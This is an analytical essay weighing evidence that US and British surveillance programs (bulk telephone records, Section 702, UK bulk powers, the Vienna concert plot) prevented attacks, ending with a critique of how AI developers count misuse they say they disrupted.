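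PCLOB found that the bulk program had produced little of value, even though it let the NSA follow more hops and search its own database. This weakens another argument a defender could make, that the later program failed because Congress had made it too narrow and the NSA may have missed connections it would once have found.

The absence of a disaster after the program ended does not show that the country did not need it. If a program prevented one major attack every ten years on average, and such attacks occurred independently of one another, there would still be about a 61 percent chance of getting through the five years after its closure without one. The fifteen reports are better evidence because they record what the program produced while it ran.

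## The argument that foiled plots are the wrong measure

Defenders of the telephone program could accept most of these findings and still want to keep it, as Michael Morell did. Testifying in January 2014 with the other members of the President's Review Group, he called it "absolutely true" that the program had so far played no significant role in disrupting an attack (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hearing on the Report of the President's Review Group*, 2015).

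James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had complained the previous October that plots foiled were the only measure anyone used, though he admitted that "we may be part guilty of this." Techdirt's *James Clapper Still Trying To Distance Intelligence Community* (2014) replied that he and Alexander had chosen that measure when they publicized the 54 cases, and were abandoning it because the number had been discredited. That criticism of the officials is fair, but their earlier use of the measure doesn't make it a good one.

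### Insurance against a rare attack

Large terrorist attacks are rare, so a program designed to stop one may go many years without a success. That doesn't necessarily make it a waste, just as fire insurance isn't necessarily a waste of money for a homeowner whose house hasn't burned down in seven years. Geoffrey Stone, a law professor on the Review Group, told the senators that past cases could not demonstrate the program's value, which lay in the possibility that the records would one day enable the government to prevent a major attack that it otherwise could not.

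A program can be worth its cost and still go years without stopping an attack, as some invented figures show. Suppose a program costs $50 million a year and each year has a 1 percent chance of stopping an attack that nothing else would have stopped and that would have done $10 billion of damage. On average it prevents $100 million of damage a year, twice its cost. Yet the chance that it will go seven years without stopping any such attack is about 93 percent (0.99^7).

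The program breaks even when its yearly chance of success equals its cost divided by the loss it would avert. For larger losses, the chance needed to break even becomes very small.

| Loss from the attack (invented) | Yearly chance of success needed to justify $50 million | Chance of no success in seven years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | 70% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 97% |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | 99.7% |
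| $1 trillion | 0.005% | 99.97% |

The last row shows the trouble with the argument. Nobody can tell whether a program has a 1-in-20,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe each year or no chance at all, so anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any program. Suppose officials run twenty programs like the one in the example, of which one works as described and nineteen do nothing. Each has probably gone seven years without a success, and the managers of each can say that it needs to succeed only once. Keeping all twenty costs $1 billion a year and saves an average of $100 million a year.

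Home insurers avoid this problem because they know roughly how often houses burn down, and their customers can see them pay claims. The telephone program had no comparable record.

The argument also depends on how much better the database is than the next best method. If targeted requests to phone companies would stop the $10 billion attack in 0.9 percent of years and the NSA's database would stop it in 1 percent, the database adds only a tenth of a percentage point. That is worth $10 million a year, a fifth of what the database costs, even though it could prevent a catastrophe. None of these figures includes the loss of privacy, which most opponents considered the main harm.

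Morell partly accepted this in his own recommendations. He and his colleagues wanted the phone companies or another private organization to hold the records, with a court order required for each search except in an emergency. When Dianne Feinstein read out his argument that a program could be important without having been essential, all four of his colleagues agreed with it. But they wanted to insure against losing the ability to search telephone records, and did not think the NSA had to keep those records itself.

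### Whether telephone records would have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar

As evidence that this insurance would work, defenders cited the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, a September 11 hijacker who had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recounted that the NSA was listening to the calls without knowing where he was, and that the CIA knew about him but did not tell the FBI, although he was living with an FBI informant.

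A search of telephone records would have given the NSA the San Diego number at the first hop, provided the database included the right company's records. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, made this claim to senators. OpEdNews, a harsh critic of the program, quotes him as saying, "we would have been able to identify that particular telephone number in San Diego."

That is reasonable as a claim about a telephone number. Morell's claim that the program would "likely" have prevented the attack also requires four steps to succeed: an analyst runs the search and passes on the result, the FBI treats it as urgent, agents find al-Mihdhar, and watching him exposes enough of the plot to stop it. If each step had an 85 percent chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the chance of all four would be only 52 percent. The agencies had performed far worse with the leads they already had.

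Morell told the Senate hearing that this was his personal opinion and that the group had never discussed it. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked those who agreed to raise their hands, Cass Sunstein, another law professor on the panel, said that the members were not specialists in the details of September 11. He said they had not investigated the question and were not disagreeing with Morell.

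The case also does not show that *bulk* records were needed, because none of the database's usual advantages would have mattered. The calls ran directly between the safe house and San Diego, so one hop was enough. They were recent, so phone companies should still have had the records. Al-Mihdhar stayed in San Diego until June 2000, so waiting several days for an answer would probably have done no harm.

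PCLOB is therefore convincing when it concludes that the government could have asked the companies for calls to and from the Yemeni number. The board went further in a passage that Just Security quotes, saying bulk collection was also unnecessary "to make similar discoveries in the future." This is true when investigators know the foreign number and the suspect has called it directly. It is less certain when the suspect is linked to the number only through an unknown third person, as in Moalin's case.

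A request to every company might even have worked better than the NSA's database. At a February 2014 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, published as *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015), Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited reports that the program collected perhaps 30 percent of calls. David Medine, the board's chairman, would not confirm the figure in public and said it would not change his recommendation. A search of a database with gaps that large in 2000 could easily have missed the San Diego calls.

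Richard Clarke, a member of the Review Group who had been a senior White House counterterrorism official in 2001, pointed to another ordinary tool, the warrant. He told the senators that if the agencies had shared what they knew, the FBI could have obtained one from the surveillance court to monitor the telephones. He also warned that nobody could say accurately how changing one fact would have changed history. Patrick Leahy ignored that warning later in the hearing when he said, with no better evidence than Morell had for his "likely," that the information the government already had "would have prevented 9/11."

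Feinstein was more careful, and had told the October hearing that the telephone program, working with others, would give the government "an opportunity to pick that up." But she also said there would be no opportunity without such technology, although al-Mihdhar's history shows several opportunities that required no new technology.

### What would count against an insurance claim

Techdirt (2014) mocked the program's defenders for first claiming that it had prevented 54 attacks and then calling it a "nice insurance policy." The insurance argument is much harder to test, though the change does not make it wrong. Its defenders should be able to say what experience would persuade them to give up the program.

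Plots that the program missed are one kind of evidence about its value, and PCLOB's majority cited three. How much a missed plot counts against the program depends on whether the plotters made calls that a search could have found. If they communicated only online, the miss shows a limit to what the program can detect, which also matters in deciding whether to fund it.

Smaller successes are more informative because they should happen more often. A program that could expose a large conspiracy through telephone calls should also expose some fundraisers, recruiters and minor accomplices. In seven years the telephone program arguably identified one unknown suspect, Moalin. That is a poor record for a system meant to find such connections, though it doesn't prove the program would have missed a larger conspiracy.

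The NSA could also have tested the database directly by searching it for foreign numbers whose American contacts the FBI had already identified by other means, and counting how many of those contacts turned up. It could then have timed phone companies answering the same queries, which would have shown what the database added. Neither PCLOB nor the Review Group published results from such a test.

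Clapper's position in 2015 is weaker evidence. Common Dreams (2015) quotes him saying that he and the attorney general had supported leaving the records with the phone companies, which suggests he did not think the country's safety depended on the NSA holding them. But he called that arrangement the only realistic option "if we're going to have this at all," so he may have been settling for what Congress would accept.

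He also warned, by the same account, that if Congress took away Section 215 and something happened as a result, it should be ready to take some of the blame. It is unclear whether he meant only the telephone program or also the other orders under that section. The warning helps explain why the insurance argument works so well politically. Legislators may be blamed for an attack if they end a useful program, but they will probably not be criticized for keeping a useless one.

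### Speed and records of the past

A more concrete defense is that the NSA's database could do things targeted requests could not. On speed, Feinstein told the Review Group that, according to Alexander, the NSA had gone to the surveillance court in 2009 and found that collecting the information it needed took an average of nine days.

Nine days can be too long to wait for a court order. The FBI identified Zazi on September 7, 2009, so an order that took nine days would have arrived on September 16, after agents had searched the apartments in Queens. But agents could demand his call records with a national security letter, which did not require a court order. Morell told Feinstein that if the process took nine days, the government should make it faster. The group had also proposed letting analysts search first in an emergency and go to the court afterward.

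The administration soon accepted part of this reasoning. In February 2014, at the attorney general's request, the surveillance court began requiring a judge's approval before the NSA searched for a phone number, except in emergencies. Officials evidently thought the program could still work with some delay in ordinary cases.

Past records are a harder problem because investigators can start collecting a new suspect's communications today, but they can find out whom he called last year only if somebody kept the records. In January 2014 President Obama asked Clapper to assess whether new software could make it easier to collect information about specific targets instead of in bulk. Clapper's office passed the question to the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

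The answer came in the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015). The intelligence agencies had given its committee three kinds of unclassified examples:

- contact chaining;
- finding the new telephone numbers or email addresses of a target who keeps changing them to avoid surveillance;
- triage, which means sorting a list of numbers or addresses by how urgent a threat their users pose.

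All three rely partly on old records. The committee concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection for answering questions about the past once a new target became known.

Associated Press' *Science panel* (2015) carried the headline "no alternative to bulk collection" and described the committee as upholding the practice on scientific grounds. The committee's conclusion was narrower. It wrote that other sources could partly replace bulk collection, including communications companies' records, if the companies keep them long enough and agencies can get them quickly. It also suggested that better profiles of likely targets could help agencies collect more of what they would later need, though such profiles would raise their own privacy concerns.

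The committee considered many kinds of bulk collection around the world, including collection of the content of foreign communications. It did not ask whether the lost information would matter enough to justify the loss of privacy, and it could not find a broadly useful measure for deciding that. It said that its conclusion did not conflict with the judgments of PCLOB and the Review Group, and that bulk collection did not necessarily have to continue.

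The defenders are right that ending bulk collection means permanently losing some information. For American telephone calls, most of that information is older than the eighteen months that companies had to keep their records. PCLOB checked whether the database's older records had made a difference in any of the twelve cases and found no sign that they had.

### Clapper's "peace of mind" measure

Clapper gave two examples of the program's value when he proposed his "peace of mind" measure in October 2013, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing transcript. After the Boston Marathon bombing, officials used "these tools" to check whether there was a further plot involving New York. That summer, a threat from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen led the United States to close several diplomatic posts in the Middle East. Overseas surveillance produced several leads pointing to the United States,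 and officials checked each one and found no connection to a domestic plot.

In the op-ed that Hot Air reproduced, Morell described a similar experience from his last days at the CIA that summer. Rachel Brand, one of PCLOB's dissenters, told senators that if the government learns of a plot abroad and can establish that there is no threat at home, it may not have to ground every airplane in the country.

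This is a real benefit that a list of foiled plots would leave out. But a negative result is valuable only if it is accurate enough to change a decision. In the earlier hypothetical example, searching a half-complete database reduced the chance that a suspect had an American contact from 20 percent to 11 percent. If officials would ground flights whenever the chance was above 15 percent, they would let the planes fly after the search. If their limit was 5 percent, they would still ground the flights. Searching a database with 95 percent coverage would reduce the chance to about 1 percent, which is below either limit.

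Simply counting reassuring searches would be a bad way to apply Clapper's measure, because an empty database would return a negative result every time and get a perfect score. To judge the NSA's searches, a reviewer would need to know how often they missed real contacts and which decisions officials changed because of the results.

Clapper's examples do not show that the telephone records ruled out a domestic link, or that the surveillance program was needed to do so. In the Yemen case, he did not say whether the records ruled out a link or whether FBI agents did so by investigating the people involved. Officials could also have asked the phone companies directly about a handful of urgent foreign numbers.

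Techdirt noted that Clapper's critics could make the obvious retort that people would have more peace of mind if the NSA stopped collecting their records. This is partly a joke, but if reassurance for officials counts in the program's favor, the unease of the people whose records they hold should count against it.

### Sources that work in combination

Finally, defenders of the programs argue that intelligence work combines many pieces of information, so it is a mistake to ask which one stopped a plot. Wittes described information as "cumulative, not binary." Alexander said at the October hearing that the telephone program was "the start" of an inquiry and that investigators used it to learn where to look further.

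It can be impossible to divide credit fairly among several sources, but this doesn't explain why the telephone program scored so badly on the but-for test, in which reviewers asked what would have happened without it. Suppose an informant's tip and a telephone record are useless separately but together raise the chance of stopping a plot from 10 percent to 60 percent. Removing either one lowers the chance by 50 percentage points, so each gets full credit under the test, which, if anything, overstates the contribution of sources that depend on each other.

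Counting foiled plots gives no credit to sources that duplicate one another, and PCLOB found such duplication in most of the cases where the records had supplied details about known suspects. In three of the four public cases, the inquiry that Alexander described had also started with information from another source.

A duplicate source can still be worth having as a backup. In the earlier example of an informant and a wiretap, either one gave the FBI a 90 percent chance of stopping a plot, and losing both reduced it to 20 percent. If the informant has a 10 percent chance of disappearing, the wiretap raises the chance of stopping a plot by an average of 7 percentage points. This is a better argument for the telephone program than the claim that intelligence can't be divided into parts. But investigators could already use the phone companies' own records as a backup for the NSA's database.

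## Reviews that found value in Section 702 and British bulk powers

In a second report, published in July 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board judged Section 702 valuable. The law allows the US government to collect the messages of targeted foreigners abroad. Six months earlier, the Board had found little value in the telephone records program. Investigators could get most of what that program produced through requests to phone companies, but they had no comparably easy substitute for Section 702.

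### The cases that Section 702 started

Most of the terrorism cases the board reviewed came from the agencies' 2013 list of 54, and the agencies had added a few since. Section 702 was the "initial catalyst" that identified unknown terrorists or plots in about thirty cases, and it supported an existing investigation in about twenty others. By the board's rough count, the cases led to well over a hundred arrests. About fifteen cases had some connection to the United States and about forty were entirely foreign, close to the 13 and 41 that Alexander had announced.

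The list was therefore fairly good evidence for Section 702, though it was poor evidence for the telephone program. Senator Leahy had said the same in July 2013 after reading it. The board was not surprised that surveillance of particular people, whom the government already knew something about, was more productive than a database of everyone's calls. In most of the cases, the NSA was monitoring someone it had reason to link to terrorism, discovered a specific plot, and passed the information on for a short, intensive investigation that ended in arrests.

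The thirty cases that Section 702 started were not all foiled plots. The board's category included cases that turned up a terrorist but no plot, and one of its two public examples involved a plot that the board later described as abandoned. In January 2014, the board said Khalid Ouazzani's associates had roles in a "nascent plot" against the New York Stock Exchange. In July, it called the same plot "abandoned" and said the men had previously been part of it. By the July account, Section 702 usefully led the FBI to supporters of al-Qaeda, but they had already dropped the plan.

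Even when Section 702 surveillance started a case, another method might have started it too. The board had compared each case from the telephone program with what a targeted request could have produced, but it discussed the alternatives to Section 702 mostly in general terms. One was a traditional order from the surveillance court, which requires probable cause to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power. Preparing an application often took weeks, although in an emergency the attorney general could authorize surveillance at once and apply within seven days. The board conceded that a traditional order might have been enough "in some instances." Another alternative was surveillance outside the United States under a presidential order, which sometimes captured the same messages.

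Its main argument was about scale. The government targeted 89,138 people under Section 702 in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025. If a traditional application took one lawyer one working day (an invented and generous figure), the 2025 targets would have required about 1,600 lawyers working all year. Many targets would not have qualified for a traditional order anyway, because Section 702 allows the NSA to monitor someone who merely knows something about a terrorist. The government would need traditional orders only for the targets that turned out to matter, but it can't tell in advance which those will be. Before September 2009, the address of the courier to whom Najibullah Zazi wrote was one among many. The board wrote that without the resulting tip, Zazi's attack "might have succeeded."

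The board did not publish how many people were targeted because of terrorism, so outsiders cannot calculate how often such surveillance leads to a case.

### David Anderson's review of British bulk powers

A British review two years later was even more favorable, and it covered actual bulk collection. In 2016 Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Bill, which set out in one law what the intelligence agencies could collect. The opposition Labour Party wanted an independent assessment of whether the agencies needed the bill's bulk powers. The government assigned it to David Anderson, a barrister who was then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, and he published his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* in August.

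Anderson chose three people to help him: Robert Nowill, a former technology director at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA; Gordon Meldrum, a former senior officer of the National Crime Agency; and Cathryn McGahey, a barrister experienced in cases with secret evidence. All had high security clearances. They studied about sixty cases supplied by GCHQ, the domestic security service MI5 and the foreign intelligence service MI6, along with the intelligence reports behind them, and questioned about 85 officials. They also read internal documents in which the agencies assessed the strengths and limits of these powers. Those documents are useful evidence because officials did not write them to persuade Parliament.

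The team asked whether the agencies could have obtained the same results another way, for example by intercepting one person's calls, requesting particular records or recruiting an informant. Anderson concluded that alternatives sometimes existed but were often slower, more dangerous, more intrusive, more expensive or less effective.

| Power | What it allows | Anderson's verdict on the operational case |
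|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Collecting large volumes of mainly international communications as they cross networks | Proven |
| Bulk acquisition | Obtaining records of communications, without their content, from telecommunications companies | Proven |
| Bulk personal datasets | Holding large files, such as travel records, that mostly concern people of no interest | Proven |
| Bulk equipment interference | Hacking many devices abroad | Distinct, but not yet proven |

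He could not call the case for bulk hacking proven because the power was too new to have a record to examine. He was stricter than the American officials who had used the insurance argument, since he did not treat a plausible future benefit as a demonstrated one.

Liberty, a civil liberties group that had called for an independent inquiry, said the review was rushed and that former officials were in effect judging their own side's work. Nowill and Meldrum knew how to question an agency's account of an operation, but they may also have shared its assumptions. A more serious problem is that the agencies helped choose the cases. The American telephone program had failed even on cases that officials selected. Successes in selected cases show that the power has sometimes worked, but not how often it fails or how many innocent people's records the agencies search for each success.

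Anderson's review was also limited to whether the powers were useful, not whether they were worth the intrusion or had adequate safeguards. A reader could therefore accept all four verdicts and still oppose the bill. His only recommendation was to create a panel of technical experts to advise on changing technology and on ways to reduce the effect on privacy. Parliament passed the bill that November.

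Bulk acquisition was the closest British equivalent of the American telephone program, but Anderson did not think the American finding applied to it. Differences between the programs give his conclusion some support. The NSA could search its records only for terrorism, while the British agencies could also search theirs for spies and other threats to national security. British records could show where a telephone had been, whereas American companies removed cell tower locations before sending theirs. And MI5 ran its own investigations, so an officer could search the records and act on the result, while the NSA had to pass its leads to the FBI.

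These differences explain how similar records could be more useful in Britain, but they do not show that British agencies needed everyone's records, because a request to a telephone company can also produce a suspect's locations. On whether bulk collection was necessary, the public depends on Anderson's judgment of cases it can read only in outline.

### The split over searches for Americans

PCLOB reviewed Section 702 again in 2023. All five members again thought the country was safer with the program, but they split three to two over U.S. person queries, which are searches of the collected messages for information about a particular American.

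The majority wanted the surveillance court to approve these searches before officials could read the results, except in situations such as emergencies. They considered the searches the program's most serious threat to privacy. The FBI had run millions of them in the preceding years, many improperly, and the government had given the board little evidence of what they achieved. The dissenters, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, thought court approval would slow the searches so much that the government would lose an important means of preventing attacks at home.

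The board described useful searches in passages that PCLOB's staff quoted in 2026. FBI agents use them to check a tip, decide whether to open an investigation, or look for links between an American and a foreign threat. They also search for possible victims. For example, if foreign hackers may have broken into a company's email, the FBI can run a search to learn whether to warn the company.

The NSA found Zazi's emails because it was already reading the courier's account, so nobody had to search for an American. Cases like his are good evidence for collecting foreigners' messages, but they don't help much in deciding whether the FBI should need a judge's approval to search the collection for Americans. To justify the current rules, supporters would need cases where a search helped and where waiting for a judge's approval, or being refused it, would have led to a worse result.

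The number of searches has since fallen 94 percent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the online community anoni.net. If most of the earlier searches had been essential, a fall this large should have done serious damage, and officials campaigning for renewal would have had good reason to publicize it. But leads missed because nobody searched for them may go unnoticed. PCLOB's staff warned that paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment for mistakes might be discouraging useful searches as well as unnecessary ones.

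The recent figures may also be too low. Savage and Barnes (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that an FBI tool had let analysts select the messages of particular people who had been in contact with a foreign target. When analysts used it to view an American's messages, the system did not record a search. The FBI switched the tool off, but nobody could count the unrecorded searches. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to similar tools at several agencies.

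### What the 2026 percentages measure

Congress had set Section 702 to expire on April 20, 2026, and the agencies again published evidence of its value. *FISA 702 Headlines*, a two-page fact sheet from the U.S. Intelligence Community, stated that in 2025 information from Section 702 appeared in 63 percent of articles in the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary prepared for the president each morning, and in 24 percent of the NSA's intelligence reports. The fact sheet also stated that this information supported NSA reporting on 100 percent of the president's intelligence priorities, and that 90 percent of the synthetic drug disruptions that the CIA enabled "relied in some way on" it.

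The first three figures measure use of Section 702 information. An article in the Daily Brief counts toward the 63 percent if it contains any Section 702 information reported by the NSA, even a detail that an informant had already supplied. The figure does not show whether the article changed what the president did. The 100 percent figure is even less informative, because the agencies had reported the same result for 2023 and the figure would fall only if the program contributed nothing on some priority.

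The Daily Brief figure has barely changed for years. It was 60 percent in 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *FISA Section 702 Top Headlines* (2024), then 59 percent in 2024 and 63 percent in 2025. The number of targets grew by 20 percent between 2024 and 2025, from 291,824 to 349,823. That much additional collection would probably lead to some increase in use, even if the new material was no more valuable.

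The drug figure comes closer to measuring an outcome because it concerns disruptions, but its wording has varied. For 2023, the agencies said that 70 percent of the CIA's disruptions with partners "stemmed from" Section 702. PCLOB's staff, citing March 2025 testimony by the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, wrote that the program was "responsible for" 90 percent of successful interdictions. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that the program provided information supporting the interdictions, a much weaker claim.

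Even so, the usage figures are better evidence than they would be for a minor source. If other sources could have supplied the same information for nine in ten of the Daily Brief articles that drew on Section 702, losing the program would still weaken about 6 percent of all Daily Brief articles. The agencies also put the program's unique cost at 4 percent of the NSA's collection budget in 2022, while 23 percent of the NSA's reports in 2023 contained its information. By comparison, the telephone program that ran from 2015 to 2019 contributed to only fifteen reports. These comparisons make it very unlikely that Section 702 is useless, though they don't measure how many attacks it has prevented.

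### The staff report of April 2

PCLOB's third report on Section 702 appeared eighteen days before the deadline. The board approved the project in December 2024, when it still had a quorum, but the next month President Trump removed the three members who had formed the 2023 majority. DiZinno's seat was already vacant, so Williams, the other dissenter, was the only member left. Because the board no longer had a quorum, its staff issued the report under a policy for such periods. It includes a note that no board with a quorum had voted on or approved it.

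The staff's facts could be right even without a vote. The staff received briefings and a large amount of classified material, and gave Congress a longer classified version. But the earlier reports had included members' objections, and in 2026 none of the members who had supported court approval for the searches remained.

The staff concluded that the country was safer with Section 702. They wrote that they had been told of several threats to life and critical infrastructure since 2023 that were "thwarted or averted in part" because of U.S. person queries, but they did not say how many threats there were or how much the queries contributed. According to the footnotes, most of the public examples came from correspondence with the agencies, an FBI web page or a set of "vignettes" supplied by the intelligence agencies. For most of these examples, the public version does not explain what investigators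 could have done without the program.

The most detailed example of a useful search is from 2023 and involves an American who had researched specific infrastructure sites for a possibly imminent attack. FBI agents had already identified him when they first searched for him in the Section 702 data. Repeated searches helped them follow his plans as he moved between messaging platforms, and they disrupted the attack less than a month after identifying him.

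This is good evidence that the searches were useful, but weaker evidence against requiring court approval. A judge would probably approve a search on a suspect who is choosing targets for an attack, and an emergency exception could cover the most urgent searches. But if agents needed the results of the first search to persuade a judge, a strict warrant rule could have delayed them.

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, argued to Congress in January 2026 that it would be a mistake to require a separate warrant for information the government had already collected lawfully, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Supporters of a warrant reply that the government collected an American's messages by targeting someone else, so it never had to show a judge why it should read them.

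The staff also reported that 98.5 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans between April and November 2024 complied with the rules. They considered the privacy risk from the FBI's unrecorded filter searches minimal, because the results would nearly always have overlapped with an earlier search. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, which favors tighter limits, told Savage and Barnes that the court's ruling on filters undermined the argument that agencies had tracked and reported all their searches properly. Her objection concerns privacy and record keeping, so it does not contradict the examples of threats averted, but it does mean that the compliance rate covers only recorded searches.

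### Who stopped the attack on the Vienna concerts?

The best-known success in the 2026 campaign was stopping a plot against Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna in August 2024. Austrian police arrested the main suspect, a 19-year-old follower of the Islamic State, two days before the first show. They found chemicals and technical devices in his home, and the organizer canceled all three concerts. In May 2026 an Austrian court sentenced him to 15 years in prison after he pleaded guilty to terrorism offenses, and gave another man 12 years.

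The plot was therefore much more definite than the one against the New York Stock Exchange, but officials have disagreed widely about how deadly it would have been. ABC News' *CIA official* quotes CIA deputy director David Cohen saying in August 2024 that the plotters wanted to kill "tens of thousands" of people. David Barnea, a former head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later spoke of up to hundreds of deaths. The suspect had failed to get guns but had also considered attacking with knives. *Israeli embassy original target in Taylor Swift terror plot* (Linn, 2025) reports that experts found he had made too little explosive to cause serious damage. An attack on a crowd outside the stadium could still have killed many people, but nothing made public suggests he had the means to kill tens of thousands.

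The suspect's lawyer accused the Austrian authorities of exaggerating the case to obtain new surveillance powers. The guilty plea makes the plot hard to dismiss, though it doesn't show how close the suspect was to carrying it out.

Several intelligence services have claimed credit for stopping him. Cohen said the Austrians could make the arrests because the CIA and its partners had told them what the group was planning. Austria's interior minister said Austrian investigators could not legally monitor text messages, which suggests that they needed foreign help. In the 2026 fact sheet, the American agencies credited Section 702 with helping to "discover and thwart" an attack on an unnamed concert in Europe. The CIA confirmed in April that this was the Vienna plot.

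In November 2026 Barnea described Israel's part for the first time. Berman, in *Ex-Mossad chief says agency helped foil ISIS terror plot*, quotes him as saying "the initial threat warning came from our Austrian partners." He said Mossad then used its own intelligence-processing abilities to uncover the network, which led to the arrests.

This does not necessarily contradict the CIA's statement that it had alerted Austria, because Barnea may have meant only that the Austrians were the first to warn Mossad. The public accounts fit two sequences of events. The Americans could have intercepted messages under Section 702 and told the Austrians, who then asked Mossad for help and made the arrests with what Mossad found. Or Austria could have had an early warning of its own, to which the Americans added the crucial details.

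| Who claims credit | Claimed contribution | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Section 702 helped discover the plot, and the CIA told Austria about it | Whether Austria already had a warning, and whether the Americans could have learned of the plot another way |
| Israel | Mossad analyzed the information and uncovered the network | What it added to what Austria already had from the United States |
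| Austria | Police found and arrested the suspects | How much they could have learned without foreign help |

All three claims may be true. If the Americans discovered the plot, the Israelis identified the network's members and the Austrians made the arrests, each step may have been necessary, and each country could then accurately say that the attack would have gone ahead without its help. But a reader who added up their lists of successes would count three foiled plots instead of one. Linn, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that agencies from at least six countries took part, so the same plot could appear on six lists. A single country could also count it more than once, if the CIA, the NSA and the managers of Section 702 each listed it.

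The but-for test can produce the opposite error. If the American and Israeli services each had enough information to identify the suspect, neither would pass the test, and the total would be zero even though foreign intelligence helped stop the plot. To avoid both errors, an analyst would have to count plots, list every contributor to each one, then ask what would have happened without a particular source.

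The American claim soon became simpler, as the claim about 54 events had. Savage and Barnes wrote that Section 702 had "helped thwart" the attack. By June, IBTimes UK's *The Spy Law That Stopped a Taylor Swift Concert Attack* gave the law sole credit in its headline. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* still used more careful wording, saying the program had "helped protect" concertgoers.

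### What the lapse of June 2026 changed

Congress passed two short extensions in April 2026 after failing to agree on a longer renewal. On June 11 the House rejected a further extension of three weeks by 198 votes to 218, under a procedure that required two-thirds support, and the law expired the next day. The long argument over warrants was part of the reason, but McDaniel (2026), reporting for NPR, also described concern in both parties about President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence.

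Surveillance under Section 702 continued because the surveillance court had approved the program for another year on March 17, and the law kept existing orders in force until they expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still hand over communications, keep their protection from lawsuits when they do, and can be held in contempt if they refuse a court order. In 2008 the surveillance court had decided that similar orders remained binding after an earlier law expired, though defenders had still worried that some companies might stop cooperating and force the government to go to court.

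The months after June 12 cannot show whether the country is safe without Section 702, because the country has not yet been without it. Blaming an attack during that period on the lapse would also require evidence that the lapse had interrupted collection.

Congress ended the government's ability to renew the Section 702 program when the court's approval runs out in mid-March 2027. After that, agencies would generally need an individual court order for each target whose communications they collect inside the United States, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Shortly before the lapse, the Republican chairmen of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify which targets they might lose and how else they could monitor them. A careful answer would supply much of what the fact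 sheets leave out by comparing Section 702 with the next best method for each target.

Congress had still not renewed Section 702 by early December 2026. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director wrote to Congress urging it to act and warning that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. Supporters hoped to add the renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress took office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as saying that a renewal passed in 2027 would be "a very different 702." Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, which made new privacy limits more likely.

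More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defense bill, arguing that Congress should debate the program separately and require a warrant or other court order to search for Americans. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reported that the March ruling on the filter tools was still secret in mid-November, two months after the legal deadline for declassifying it. Negotiators were still working on the defense bill on December 2, and the House and Senate were due to adjourn on December 17 and 18.

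## Harms that AI developers say they have prevented

AI developers publish accounts of misuse they have interrupted. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has done so since February 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, issue similar reports. Like the intelligence agencies in 2013, these companies hold most of the evidence, choose which cases to describe, and benefit if readers conclude that their safeguards work. Their wording is usually more careful than "54 attacks thwarted," and most of their figures do not concern attacks.

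### What the companies mean by "disrupt"

All three companies say they disrupt malicious activity. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page on how its investigators work, defines disruption this way: "We ban the accounts involved in the activity to cut off access to Claude." By this definition, Anthropic has disrupted an operation once the people behind it lose their accounts, regardless of what they have already stolen or do next. Google (2026) described disruption as a goal when it wrote in February that it had disabled accounts "in order to disrupt malicious activity."

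A report can therefore describe an operation as disrupted even though the attackers succeeded. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company wrote that it disrupted the activity in every one. In one case, a Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. In another, criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* described the response more exactly, reporting that Anthropic said it had banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards in each case.

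By October 2025, OpenAI had "disrupted and reported over 40 networks that violated our usage policies," according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The company said this included preventing authoritarian regimes from using AI to control populations or coerce other states. This claim concerns who used OpenAI's product, and a government that loses access to ChatGPT may go on controlling its population by other means. "Network" is also a broad unit, as "event" was in the 2013 claims about surveillance programs. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) range from romance scams to covert influence operations.

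Account bans are easier to define but provide less information about the people involved. Anthropic based an analysis of hacking on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. One hacker may open several accounts, so 832 bans could mean far fewer than 832 hackers. If the number doubled the following year, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy.

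A blocked request is even weaker evidence of a prevented harm. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* describes a test in which the writer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a hacking program, and it refused. A company counting blocked requests could include that one, although the writer was only testing the safeguard and had no victim in mind.

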